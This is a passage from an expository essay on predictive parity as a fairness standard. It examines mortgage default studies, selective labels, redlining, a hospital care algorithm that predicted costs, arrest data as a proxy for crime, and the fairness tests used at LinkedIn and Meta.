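The second assumption is harder to defend because it concerns things that even the lender does not know. Yinger's example is whether a borrower has friends or relatives who could help with missed payments. Suppose that Black applicants in the earlier illustration are more likely to lose their jobs, which lowers their true chance of repaying by six points. Approved Black borrowers then repay 84% of the time, compared with 85% for white borrowers. These rates would wrongly suggest that the lender favors Black applicants,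 when it actually holds them to a much higher standard.

Better data would not necessarily help. If researchers could see everything the lender sees, they would be comparing Black and white borrowers with the same chance of repaying, say 90%. These borrowers would default equally often whether or not the lender discriminated. Galster described this as a dilemma, because the test cannot detect discrimination if there are too few unobserved factors, and its result could have other causes if there are too many. Ross, Galster and Yinger (1996), in *Rejoinder to Berkovec, Canner, Gabriel, and Hannan*, pointed out that studies of loan approvals do not have this problem, because more complete data make them more accurate.

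Yinger also argued that the data recorded foreclosures rather than missed payments. If lenders foreclosed more quickly on minority borrowers, that alone would raise those borrowers' recorded default rates. Berkovec, Canner and colleagues (1996) gave a reasonable answer in *Response to Critiques of “Mortgage Discrimination and FHA Loan Performance”*. If lenders were more patient with white borrowers, only the worst of those cases would end in foreclosure, so losses per default should be higher for them. The researchers found that losses were higher for Black borrowers.

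They conceded that their results did not prove that there was no discrimination, and that either unobserved factors or a true difference in default risk might explain the gap. They maintained only that the data did not support a finding of widespread discrimination due to prejudice. They also noted that missing variables bias approval studies in the opposite direction, towards finding discrimination where there is none. Ross and colleagues thought that even this limited claim went too far, and that the study showed only that any discrimination was too small to outweigh the difference in underlying default risk. Brueckner (1996), in *Default Rates and Mortgage Discrimination*, sided with the critics but observed that the original paper had already acknowledged their points.

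*Discrimination, Competition, And Loan Performance In FHA Mortgage Lending*, a later study by Berkovec, Canner and colleagues (1998), compares default gaps across more and less competitive markets. Prejudice costs a lender money, so it should be stronger where lenders face little competition. Statistical discrimination, in which lenders use race to predict risk, should not vary in this way. The comparison therefore does not need the default gap to be zero in the absence of prejudice.

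If Black borrowers had defaulted less than similar white borrowers, that would have been reason to suspect a double standard, because the likely biases in the data make Black borrowers' relative default rates look higher. Equal or higher default rates rule out very little, but policy writers have treated them as decisive. R Street Institute's *Consider default rates when assessing claims of disparate impact*, using FHA loans from 2013 to 2017, argues that if a group's default rates are the same or higher, "there is no problem". By that standard, a lender that satisfies predictive parity could not be discriminating.

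### What a lender's books contain

The Boston study and the default studies used different records because lenders learn whether applicants repay only if they approve them. Researchers use the term selective labels for data like this, where the outcome is known only for people who received a particular decision.

A lender observes repayment only for the applicants it approves, so it can compute PPV from its own books but not NPV. It also can't compute the false negative rate or the false positive rate, because both require outcomes for approved and refused applicants. Zeng, Dobriban and Cheng (2022), in *Fair Bayes-Optimal Classifiers Under Predictive Parity*, give this as a reason why measures such as predictive parity are more widely applicable than error rates.

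The other measures are misleading when computed only from approved applicants. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, consider equality of opportunity, which requires lenders to approve the same share of creditworthy applicants in each group. Among approved applicants that share is always 100%, because everyone in the data got a loan. The measured gap between groups is therefore zero, however many creditworthy people the lender refused. Valdrighi and colleagues also warn that a system trained to minimize the gap among approved applicants can learn to hide the gap among all applicants.

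One of the two main ways to fill in the missing outcomes is to train a model on past borrowers and use it to predict whether refused applicants would have repaid. Errors in these predictions can distort the comparison between groups, even if they are the same size in both. In the loan example at the start, the bank refuses 40% of group A and 80% of group B, and the base rates are 0.6 and 0.4. Suppose the model overestimates repayment among refused applicants by 10 points in each group. The estimated base rates are then 0.64 and 0.48, so the gap appears to be 16 points instead of 20. Group B's estimate rises more because the bank refused a larger share of its applicants.

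The second way is to approve some applicants whom the lender would normally refuse. If the bank lent to 100 randomly chosen people from among the 800 it refused in group B, about 30 would repay, so it could estimate the FOR of 0.3. About 70 would default, at a cost to both the bank and the borrowers. Valdrighi and colleagues combine both approaches. Their algorithm gives more weight to past borrowers who resemble the people it now refuses, and it is rewarded for approving a wider range of applicants so that the data include such borrowers. In simulations based partly on real data, it did about as well as a system given every applicant's outcome.

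Even PPV can be measured only on loans a lender has already made. If a new model would approve some applicants whom the old one refused, nobody knows their repayment rate until they have had loans. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) warns that fairness guarantees for people selected by past decisions may not hold for the wider population a new model will be used on.

The two populations can also differ in composition. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) analyzes data from the Australian bank CommBank, in which applicants from disadvantaged regions made up 21.7% of applications but 19.7% of funded loans. A loan counts as funded only if the bank approves it and the applicant accepts the terms, so some of this difference may reflect applicants' choices. The bank also observed default only within the first five months, so its PPV figures would miss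 most of the life of a loan.

### Excluding people who would have repaid

The most serious objection to predictive parity is that a lender can satisfy it while deliberately excluding almost everyone in a group, because randomly rejecting good applicants leaves PPV unchanged. Suppose 100 people apply from each of groups A and B, and in each group 50 have a 90% chance of repaying and 50 have a 30% chance. The lender approves all 50 strong applicants in group A but only 5 of the 50 in group B, chosen at random. The expected PPV is 90% in both groups.

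| | Approved | Expected to repay | PPV | Refused | Expected to have repaid | NPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 50 | 45 | 90% | 50 | 15 | 70% |
| Group B | 5 | 4.5 | 90% | 95 | 55.5 | 42% |

The lender turns away 45 people in group B who are just as creditworthy as the people it approves. The five group B applicants who get loans are treated as well as anyone in group A, and PPV is 90% in both groups.

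Comparing only the marginal borrowers would not reveal the discrimination here either, because every approved applicant has a 90% chance of repaying. Infra-marginality is therefore not the problem. Default studies assume that a discriminating lender refuses the weakest members of the disfavoured group, which raises the repayment rate of those who remain. If the lender refuses people regardless of their creditworthiness, the rate does not rise. Berkovec and colleagues warned in their original paper that performance studies cannot reveal discrimination that does not change the mix of accepted loans.

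Requiring equal NPV would expose the lender, because the groups' NPVs are 70% and 42%. But predictive parity drops the NPV half of conditional use accuracy equality, and the lender has no record of NPV. This missing record is the practical reason for dropping NPV, and it is also why this kind of exclusion can go unnoticed.

A lender can achieve the same result without picking people at random. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) describes a lender that estimates risk from an applicant's neighbourhood and ignores income and credit history. This resembles redlining, which is illegal. The scores are calibrated as long as majority and minority applicants in the same neighbourhood default at similar rates.

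In a hypothetical city, half of the applicants in the east have a 95% chance of repaying and half have a 45% chance, while everyone in the west has a 90% chance. Of 100 minority applicants, 80 live in the east, compared with 20 of 100 majority applicants. The lender approves anyone whose estimated chance of repaying is at least 80%.

| What the lender uses | Minority approved | Majority approved | Minority PPV | Majority PPV |
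|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbourhood only | 20 | 80 | 90% | 90% |
| Income and credit history | 60 | 90 | 93.3% | 90.6% |

If the lender uses only neighbourhood, everyone in the east gets a score of 70% and nobody there gets a loan. The score is calibrated because 70% of eastern applicants in each group would repay. Predictive parity also holds exactly, yet the lender refuses 40 minority applicants who are safer than anyone it approves. If it used income and credit history, it would lend to three times as many minority applicants, but their PPV would be 2.7 points higher than the majority's. A strict rule requiring equal PPV would therefore permit redlining and prohibit the fairer policy, which would give the lender a reason to ignore information about individuals.

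Lenders can also produce this pattern by accident if they leave important predictors out of a model. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017) describes the reverse case, in which a court ignores information about the group it favours. Suppose 20% of white defendants would reoffend and the court detains anyone whose risk is above a threshold between 20% and 40%. A score that gives every white defendant a 20% risk is calibrated, and none of them is detained. A score that correctly sorts Black defendants into groups with 10%, 20% and 40% risk is also calibrated, but the 40% group is detained.

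### Whether other tests would catch it

A defender of predictive parity can reply that nobody proposes to use it alone, and that other tests would catch such a lender. Other tests clearly would catch the lender in the first example, which approves 50% of group A and 5% of group B. An approval study like the Boston one would find that people with identical records received different decisions, and pairs of testers posing as similar applicants could also detect the difference.

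Redlining is harder to catch. The approval rates of 80% and 20% would raise suspicion, but the lender could say that minority applicants live in riskier areas. An approval study that compared applicants with similar incomes and credit histories would find discrimination. But if the researchers also controlled for neighbourhood because the lender said it was a factor, the gap would disappear, since the lender treats everyone within a neighbourhood alike. The Boston researchers controlled for every credit characteristic that lenders said they considered, which is usually sensible but is a weakness when testing for redlining.

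*Fair and Unbiased Algorithmic Decision Making* (2019) notes that someone who has only the scores and repayment records cannot tell whether a lender has manipulated calibration. An investigator has to check whether information the lender chose not to use would have identified more good borrowers. Corbett-Davies and Goel recommend that decision-makers estimate individual risk as accurately as they can, and then treat people with similar risk alike.

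So the reply supports using predictive parity as one check among several, but only the other checks detect exclusion. A lender therefore can't rebut evidence from approval rates or applicants' files by showing that default rates are equal across groups.

### Women and men in recent mortgage data

In *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions*, Fang, Chen and Ansell (2026) linked US records of borrowers' gender to records of their credit scores and repayment. The linked data covered 9,195 mortgages from 2018, 3,794 to women and 5,401 to men. The researchers counted a borrower as defaulting if payments ever fell at least 90 days behind. By that measure, 93.1% of the women and 93.2% of the men repaid, so the lenders' original decisions came very close to predictive parity by gender.

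The researchers then trained a model to predict repayment and treated borrowers below its threshold as refused. For each of them, they calculated the effort needed to gain approval, defined as the smallest combined change in features such as credit score, income and debt that would lift the person over the threshold. Refused women needed more effort than refused men. Fang and colleagues use "predictive parity" as an umbrella term for equal selection rates, equal error rates and equal PPV, and report that the difference in effort persisted when they trained models to satisfy each of the three.

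They also trained models with a penalty for unequal effort. In one version, applicants can change each feature independently. In the other, changing one feature can affect others, such as when a higher income reduces the ratio of debt to income.

| Model | Reduction in effort gap | PPV gap between women and men |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | – | 0.47 points |
| Independent changes, strongest penalty | 60% | 0.49 points |
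| Knock-on effects, weakest to strongest penalty | 91–99% | 0.56–0.57 points |

The PPV gap barely changed while the effort gap shrank greatly. This makes sense because effort concerns the people a model refuses and PPV concerns the people it approves. However, the second version of the model was noticeably worse at ranking borrowers by risk.

The evidence on effort is weaker than the evidence on PPV. The distance between the women's and men's effort distributions varied widely across the five training runs, and Fang and colleagues caution that unequal effort does not prove unfairness, because one group may have riskier finances. The basic model was also a poor substitute for a lender, because its accuracy averaged about 72%, while approving everyone in the sample would have been 93% accurate.

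Everyone in the sample had received a mortgage. The "refused" women and men are borrowers whom a lender approved but the model would have turned down. The repayment data do not include the people whom lenders refused in 2018, so the study cannot show how far they were from getting a loan or how many would have repaid it.

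## A hospital care programme: when the predicted outcome is the wrong one

Hospitals keep records on patients whether or not they select them for a programme, so an analyst can check every prediction, whereas a lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. The analyst still has to decide which outcome to check the predictions against, and a system can have equal PPV across groups on one outcome and unequal PPV on another.

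### The score and the programme

US health systems run "high-risk care management" programmes that give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems rely on commercial software to choose the patients. By industry estimates, these tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the largest such tools, using an academic hospital's records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015.

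Patients who scored above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for the programme. If a patient scored above the 55th, the hospital asked their doctor to consider enrolling them.

The software used a patient's insurance claims from the previous year, but not their race, to predict their total medical costs in the current year. Predicting costs was reasonable because insurers record them precisely, sicker people usually have higher costs, and the programmes exist partly to save money. The Society of Actuaries also judged the ten most widely used tools by how well they predicted costs.

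### Equal costs, unequal illness

Black and white patients with the same score went on to have similar costs, but the Black patients were sicker.

| | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost, patients with the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Average cost, patients in the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Active chronic conditions, patients at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

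Blood tests and blood pressure readings also showed that, at a given score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, hypertension, kidney failure and anaemia. These measurements matter because a count of chronic conditions depends on doctors' diagnoses, and people who see doctors less often have fewer diagnoses.

The explanation is that the health system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less per year. All the patients had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues point to other barriers, such as transport, work and childcare, and to patients' relationships with doctors. In one trial they cite, Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor took up more preventive care.

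To estimate how much this affected enrolment, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier white patients above the 97th-percentile cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of those who automatically qualified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. A working algorithm would probably not achieve this increase, because the simulation used the illnesses patients turned out to have and only replaced white patients with Black ones.

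### From calibration to PPV

Obermeyer and colleagues tested calibration, not predictive parity, by comparing the average cost and average number of illnesses of Black and white patients at each score. PPV requires a yes/no outcome, such as "high cost", and pools everyone above the cut-off. Equal average costs don't guarantee equal PPV, since a few very expensive patients can raise a group's average without changing the share who count as high-cost. PPV can also differ if the groups have different mixes of scores above the cut-off, as the orange and blue borrowers did.

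The paper's evidence is better for detecting a double standard than a PPV comparison would be. At the cut-off, Black patients had an average of 4.8 conditions and white patients 3.8, so Black patients had to be sicker to qualify. Infra-marginality cannot explain this difference, because both figures describe patients right at the cut-off.

An invented example shows what an audit of PPV could miss. Suppose a hospital selects 100 Black and 100 white patients.

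| Selected patients | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| High need, high cost | 55 | 50 |
| High need, lower cost | 25 | 10 |
| Lower need, high cost | 5 | 10 |
| Lower need, lower cost | 15 | 30 |
| **PPV for high cost** | **60%** | **60%** |
| **PPV for high need** | **80%** | **60%** |

The hospital satisfies predictive parity exactly if the outcome is cost, but if the outcome is need, the two groups' PPVs differ by 20 percentage points. Being selected is a benefit here, as in lending, so the higher PPV for Black patients is a warning sign.

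The two PPVs are linked by a short equation:

measured PPV = d × true PPV + f × (1 − true PPV)

Here d is the chance that a selected person with the outcome also has the recorded stand-in for it, and f is the chance that a selected person without the outcome has the stand-in. In the example, f is 25% for both groups, but d is 69% for Black patients (55 of the 80 with high needs have high costs) and 83% for white patients (50 of 60). Because d is lower for Black patients, their measured PPV is 60% rather than the true 80%, which hides the disparity.

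### Training on a different outcome

Obermeyer and colleagues trained three models the same way on the hospital's data, each to predict a different outcome. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3% of risk. Avoidable costs are those from emergency visits and hospital stays.

| Outcome the model predicts | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
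|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model did best on the outcome it was trained to predict, but all three did reasonably well on the others. The racial make-up of the group varied much more than performance did, and the Black share nearly doubled between the first model and the last.

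Doctors did little to correct the score. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Picking patients at random within each band of scores would have given 18.3%, and picking those with the worst predicted health within each band would have given 26.9%.

It isn't obvious that chronic conditions are the right outcome. A hospital that mainly wants to save money could defend predicting costs, although Obermeyer and colleagues note that these programmes do not reduce costs overall and work mostly by preventing sudden deterioration. Ideally the hospital would select the patients who would benefit most from more nursing, and they may not be the sickest. Predictive parity can't determine which outcome to predict, because it takes the outcome as given.

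### Arrest as a stand-in for crime

In the COMPAS figures, reoffending means a new arrest. In the equation, d is then the chance that the police arrest a labelled person who reoffends, and f is the chance that they arrest a labelled person who doesn't. A group's measured PPV falls when the police miss offences and rises when they make wrongful arrests.

Suppose 70 of every 100 people labelled higher risk reoffend in each of two neighbourhoods. In the heavily policed one, officers arrest 63 of the 70 who reoffend and 3 of the 30 who do not, so the measured PPV is 66%. In the lightly policed one, they arrest 49 of the 70 and none of the 30, so the measured PPV is 49%. To make the measured PPVs equal, a designer would have to label more people higher risk in the heavily policed neighbourhood or fewer in the other, even though the label is equally reliable in both.

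Both measured figures are below the true 70%. The measured PPV is higher than the true one when wrongful arrests outnumber missed offences among labelled people, which is more likely when few of them reoffend. If only 20 in 100 reoffended, and the police arrested 18 of those 20 and 8 of the other 80, the measured PPV would be 26%, compared with a true PPV of 20%.

Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, calculated how much missed offences could change the COMPAS results. They supposed that white defendants in Broward County reoffended at the same rate as Black defendants, and that the recorded rates differed because the police missed about 294 white reoffenders, or 12% of all white defendants. For simplicity, they assumed that the police made no wrongful arrests and caught every Black reoffender. The true PPV for white defendants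 then depends on how many of the 294 had a higher-risk label.

| Share of the 294 with a higher-risk label | PPV, white defendants | PPV, Black defendants |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 63% |
| 23%, the rate for white defendants with no new arrest | 67% | 63% |
| 52%, the rate for white defendants with a new arrest | 77% | 63% |
| All | 94% | 63% |

The first and last rows are the limits that Fogliato and colleagues prove, and the middle rows apply two plausible rates to the Broward counts. If more than about 11% of the missed reoffenders had the label, the label was less reliable for Black defendants than for white ones, whereas in the arrest data it was slightly more reliable for Black defendants. Nobody knows whether the groups reoffend equally often, so this does not refute Northpointe's defence, but it does show that the defence depends on an assumption about policing.

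The evidence for that assumption varies by crime. Fogliato and colleagues cite surveys in which white people are at least as likely as Black people to use or sell drugs, yet Black people are more than twice as likely to be arrested for drug offences. For assault and robbery, *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (2021) found that arrest rates were generally higher for white offenders, possibly because police put fewer resources into solving less serious violent crimes with Black victims. This difference would lower the measured PPV for Black defendants instead. The results also depended on which crimes the researchers included, so a single correction for all arrests would be unreliable.

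A mismeasured outcome also undermines the advice to predict risk as accurately as possible from all available information. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, compare two people with the same arrest record, one from a heavily policed neighbourhood. If neighbourhood has little effect on behaviour, that person has probably committed fewer offences than the other, because it takes fewer to get the same record there. A model that uses neighbourhood will then predict new arrests better, but new crimes worse, than one that doesn't.

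They found a similar effect in the synthetic patient data that Obermeyer and colleagues released. They trained two models to predict costs, one with 150 variables and a smaller one that left out past costs and demographics. The smaller model found more patients with at least three chronic diseases at every programme size and enrolled more Black patients.

In *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) extend the argument to recidivism models. They say that critics who find these models less accurate under fairness constraints are measuring accuracy against biased arrest data, and that the constraints may correct some of the distortion. This is plausible, but they also note that reliable data on who commits crimes do not exist. Without such data, it is hard to check whether a particular constraint corrects the bias, overcorrects it or makes it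 worse.

### What changed after the study

Obermeyer and colleagues took their results to the software's manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients nationwide. At the same scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. The manufacturer and the researchers then changed the predicted outcome to an index that combined health and cost, without changing the variables or training method. The excess fell 84%, to 7,758. In 2019 they were still working on a better measure of health for a future version. According to NIHCM's *Research Insights*, a summary by the study's funder, the researchers also offered free help to remove bias from other health care algorithms.

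*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) tested AEquity, a method meant to catch the problem before a hospital uses a model. On health care costs, AEquity could identify the least biased of three possible outcomes (total costs, avoidable costs and chronic conditions) with data from 1,024 patients, about 3% of the total. It can only compare recorded outcomes, so it would help less with predicting crime.

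### Predictive parity in clinical prediction

Clinical studies from 2025 use predictive parity as one check among several, but define it differently. *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Risk Stratification in Chronic Kidney Disease Progression* reports equal PPV alongside calibration and error rates. *Machine learning for prediction of childhood mental health problems in social care* uses the term to mean both equal PPV and equal NPV. *The Potential of AI in Nursing Care*, a study of falls, defines it as equal PPV but illustrates it with a 70-year-old and a 90-year-old at the same risk, both of whom the model should flag. Flagging both is equal treatment at equal risk, which a single threshold can achieve even when PPV differs between the age groups.

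Matos, Van Calster and colleagues (2026), in *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models*, reviewed 63 fairness metrics from 42 papers. They advise using predictive parity "with caution", and only together with the difference in NPV, because both depend on a threshold that is often arbitrary. They consider conditional use accuracy equality, the stronger standard that covers both, inadvisable as a metric because it is unclear how to combine the two differences into one number, so in effect they want the differences reported separately.

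A prediction that is fair on the right outcome may still not lead to equally good care. Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models*, studied a calculator that helps doctors decide whether to use a catheter to test a feverish young child for a urinary tract infection. Removing race from the calculator brought the true positive rates for Black and other children closer together. They then estimated how good the resulting decisions were for each group. The gap fell from 0.015 to 0.007 on their scale, a change that was not statistically significant. This is weak evidence that care did not become more equal, and it concerns true positive rates, not PPV. The scale is also based on what insurers or patients might pay for each event, so it again uses costs as a proxy for health.

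When the recorded outcome may reflect unequal access to care, Matos and colleagues recommend metrics that ignore the outcome, such as equal selection rates. They suggest that one of these might have revealed the hospital's problem earlier. Comparing selection rates alone would not have done so. Black patients made up 12% of the sample and 17.7% of those above the 97th percentile, so about 4.5% of Black patients and 2.8% of white patients automatically qualified, and an auditor might have concluded that the score favoured Black patients. Conditional statistical parity, another metric in the review, compares selection rates among people who are alike in some relevant way, such as how ill they are. It could have exposed the bias, but the auditor would have needed a measure of illness, and comparing PPV for high need using that measure could also have exposed it.

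## LinkedIn: predictive parity as a company's default standard

LinkedIn, Microsoft's professional networking site, has made predictive parity its default test of whether its AI treats members equally. The company published the policy in *Disentangling and Operationalizing AI Fairness at LinkedIn* (2023). LinkedIn's models influence whom a recruiter sees first, which members appear as possible connections and who gets a notification about a job. Places near the top of a list are limited, so moving one person up moves someone else down.

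### Equal treatment and product equity

LinkedIn says it needs a framework because definitions of fairness conflict, what counts as fair depends on the product, and engineers need to know which expectations the model itself has to meet. The company splits fairness into two parts. The first, equal AI treatment, is a requirement on the model. For products that allocate scarce opportunities, this requirement is predictive parity by default. The second, product equity, covers efforts outside the model to make results fairer.

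The model behind People You May Know, a feature that suggests new connections, might estimate the chance that a suggestion leads to a connection. If suggestions scored at 10% succeed 12% of the time for women and 10% for men, the model underrates women and ranks them too low, so the engineers have to correct it. If the scores are accurate for everyone but viewers invite fewer women than men with similar careers, the model meets the standard. Any remedy, such as a redesigned page, would then be a matter of product equity.

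In *An Operational Perspective to Fairness Interventions*, LinkedIn researchers Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2023) give three reasons to favour predictive parity. They consider it easy to justify because it aims to make scores match actual outcomes, without explicitly helping or harming any group. It also lets a recruiter or another program compare two people's scores without knowing their groups. They add that enforcing it reduces accuracy only slightly, unlike enforcing criteria that equalise selection rates or error rates.

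LinkedIn concedes that equal treatment may preserve the status quo, since a model that accurately predicts who will receive invitations also predicts existing inequalities. LinkedIn's Guillaume Saint-Jacques told Fortune (2020) that treating people the same way might not make their outcomes equal, and that companies should study outcomes as closely as process. At the time, LinkedIn was testing how changes to its site affected inequality. Under its 2023 framework, LinkedIn treats this kind of concern as a matter of product equity.

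### What the formula requires

LinkedIn requires the average outcome at every score to be the same in each group. This is sufficiency across the whole range of scores, one of the other senses of "predictive parity" described earlier. It is more demanding than equal PPV at one cut-off because it also covers people with low scores.

However, meeting LinkedIn's condition doesn't guarantee equal PPV. The orange and blue borrowers met it exactly, yet their PPVs differed at the lower cut-off. A LinkedIn model could therefore pass the company's test even if its notifications succeed more often for one group than for another.

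The condition also holds when people from different groups never share a score, because there is then nothing to compare. *Detection and Mitigation of Algorithmic Bias via Predictive Parity* (DiCiccio, Hsu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a lender whose model always assigns men a default risk below 0.5 and women a risk of 0.5 or more. This model meets the condition even if women default less often than men. The paper therefore also requires that a person with a higher score not have a lower expected outcome than someone from another group with a lower score.

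### Meta's check at the cut-off

Researchers at Facebook, now Meta, published a different standard two years earlier. *Fairness On The Ground* (Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) separates a product's goals, the policies that turn those goals into rules, and the implementation of the rules. Its statistical test applies only to implementation and compares groups only at the point of decision.

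When a system removes posts for bullying, the threshold for removal depends on how bad it is to remove an innocent post compared with leaving up a bullying one, as in Petersen's model for admissions. If removing an innocent post is ten times as bad, the system should remove a post only when the chance that it is bullying is at least 91%. Bakalar and colleagues conclude that this threshold should be the same for every group if a mistake is equally bad whichever group it affects. They allow different thresholds when people have explicitly decided that errors harm one group more.

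In the following invented case, a model passes Meta's test and fails LinkedIn's.

| Score | Outcome rate, group A | Outcome rate, group B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 30% | 40% |
| 0.6 (cut-off) | 60% | 60% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 80% |

If the system removes everything that scores 0.6 or more, the errors at 0.3 and 0.9 don't affect any decision. In a ranked list they matter, because a member of group B who scores 0.3 is a better prospect than a member of group A who scores 0.35. Each company's test therefore suits the kind of decision the company mainly has in mind.

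Bakalar and colleagues measure the outcome rate at the cut-off by fitting a line through posts with nearby scores, giving the closest posts the most weight, and taking the line's value at the cut-off. A plain average of these posts would be too low because lower-scoring posts are much more common.

They reject equal error rates partly because users could exploit them. Suppose a group writes 100 bullying posts and the system misses 30. If members then add 100 blatant ones and the system catches them all, the miss rate falls from 30% to 15%. To return to 30%, the system would have to let through 60 of the original 100. Equal PPV would instead harm the group. If the system had also removed 30 innocent posts, the blatant ones would raise its PPV from 70% to 85%, and it would have to remove more of the group's innocent posts to return to 70%. The strongest reason to measure the outcome rate at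 the cut-off is that the blatant posts don't affect it.

The same approach can test the people who label posts. Bakalar and colleagues compare labellers' decisions with an expert's and use signal detection theory, a model from psychology, to work out how likely a violation must be before a labeller reports it. Suppose labellers wrongly report 5% of innocent posts and miss 20% of violations in each of two groups. If 10% of one group's posts are violations and 5% of the other's, the implied thresholds are about 23% and 13%, so the labellers are stricter with the second group even though their error rates are the same. The calculation assumes that the evidence labellers weigh follows bell curves, which fails if many posts are either obvious or ambiguous.

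### Testing and correcting a score

LinkedIn's condition needs a test that covers many scores, and the same members appear in the data again and again. DiCiccio and colleagues developed one for this situation:

1. For each group, the analyst estimates the outcome rate at a given score by averaging outcomes at nearby scores, with more weight on closer ones. With a bell-shaped weighting of width 0.05, an observation 0.05 away counts 61% as much as one exactly at the score, and one 0.1 away counts 14% as much.
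2. The analyst scales down the weight of each observation from members who appear often, so that they don't dominate the estimate.
3. The analyst compares the groups' estimates at a fixed set of scores and calculates how easily chance could produce each gap.
4. The analyst demands stronger evidence because there are many comparisons. With 20 scores and the usual 5% standard, each p-value has to be below 0.0025.

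The second step can greatly change the result. Suppose 99 members each appear once at a certain score, and 30 of them have a good outcome. Another member appears 100 times at that score, with 80 good outcomes. Pooling all the observations gives a rate of 55%, while counting each member equally gives 31%. In a simulation with 50,000 observations in each group, DiCiccio and colleagues added 10,000 observations from ten new people, which reversed which group the model seemed to favour. Their test recovered the original pattern.

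To correct a score, the analyst replaces it with the estimated outcome rate for people in the same group with that score. If men who score 0.30 succeed 36% of the time, their score becomes 0.36. DiCiccio and colleagues point out that applying one cut-off to the corrected scores has the same effect as applying a different cut-off to each group's original scores.

Many LinkedIn products add several predictions together, such as the chances that a member will like a post and comment on it. Correcting each prediction separately isn't enough, because if posts with a high predicted chance of a comment also get more likes than predicted, the total will be wrong even though each prediction is right on average. DiCiccio and colleagues instead estimate each outcome from all the scores at once. This guarantees predictive parity for the total whatever weights the company chooses, but it takes much more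 data as the number of scores grows.

A failed test does not show how much harm the model did, since a small correction might not change anyone's place in a list. DiCiccio and colleagues therefore suggest ranking people by the original scores and again by the corrected ones, then reporting how many places each group gains or loses.

### When position affects the outcome

Ranked lists create another problem, because people near the top get more attention because of their position. Roth, Saint-Jacques and Yu (2021), in *An Outcome Test of Discrimination for Ranked Lists*, adapted Becker's outcome test for an auditor who sees only the candidates' order, groups and outcomes. If the ranking is unbiased, women ranked directly above men should on average do at least as well as those men. If the men do better, swapping the two would improve the list.

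The auditor must first remove the effect of position, which a company can measure by randomising the order of some lists. Suppose the women in these pairs get clicks 5.0% of the time and the men, one place lower, get them 4.5% of the time. If moving up one place raises clicks by 20%, the men would have got 5.4% in the higher place, so the ranking undervalues them even though their raw click rate is lower.

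Roth and colleagues tried the method on InstaJobs, which notified LinkedIn members about jobs. For each of about 193,000 jobs, they ranked up to 11 notified members by the algorithm's score. Where a woman was directly above a man, the man had the better average outcome in all ten comparisons, and eight of the gaps were statistically significant. Where a man was above a woman, the man also did better. The researchers also had the original scores, which confirmed that men did better than women with the same score. InstaJobs members received notifications rather than places on a visible list, so this check did not need to account for position effects.

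The result was a bias in favour of women, as measured by the outcomes LinkedIn had chosen. Enforcing predictive parity would raise men's scores relative to women's, and with a fixed number of notifications fewer women would get one. LinkedIn has since retired this version of the algorithm.

The test can miss small biases, because the higher-ranked person may be so much the better candidate that a small penalty to the other doesn't change their order. This is infra-marginality again, and it shrinks as lists get longer and neighbouring candidates become more alike. The data also covered only members who had received a notification. LinkedIn's formula applies to low scores as well, but in practice the company has no outcomes for members it didn't notify, just as a lender has none for applicants it rejected.

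### Remedies, with group data as the last resort

LinkedIn puts the use of demographic data last in its order of remedies. Bakalar and colleagues similarly recommend looking for the root cause of a disparity, such as too little training data, missing information, a badly chosen outcome or errors in the inputs. Correcting the final scores can hide these causes without removing them.

LinkedIn's case study applies its process to People Also Viewed, which lists other profiles that visitors to a member's page have looked at. An appendix shows a rise in reports of unwanted invitations, both overall and for men, that the main text doesn't mention. This complicates the idea that exposure is simply an opportunity, because an unwanted invitation counts as a success in any measure of invitations sent but is a nuisance to the recipient.

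Hsu and colleagues tested how well engineers can achieve predictive parity without group data. They ran nearly 400 variations of about 20 methods on ten public datasets, and measured predictive parity by the gap between scores and actual outcome rates in the worst-served group. The table shows the number of datasets in which using a given amount of group data beat every method that used less.

| Where the method uses group data | Boosted decision trees | Neural networks |
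|---|---|---|
| Choosing settings or adjusting scores after training | 7 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Also during training | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Also for each live prediction | 7 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

Methods that used no group data rarely did much better than training for accuracy alone. Hsu and colleagues think this is because a general correction mostly improves scores for the largest group, while the worst errors are often in the smallest. Giving the model each person's group as an input was the simplest method and often the best overall. A promising compromise was to penalise the model during training for errors in the worst-served group, since it then needs no group data in use. None of the ten datasets came from LinkedIn, so the size of these benefits there is uncertain.

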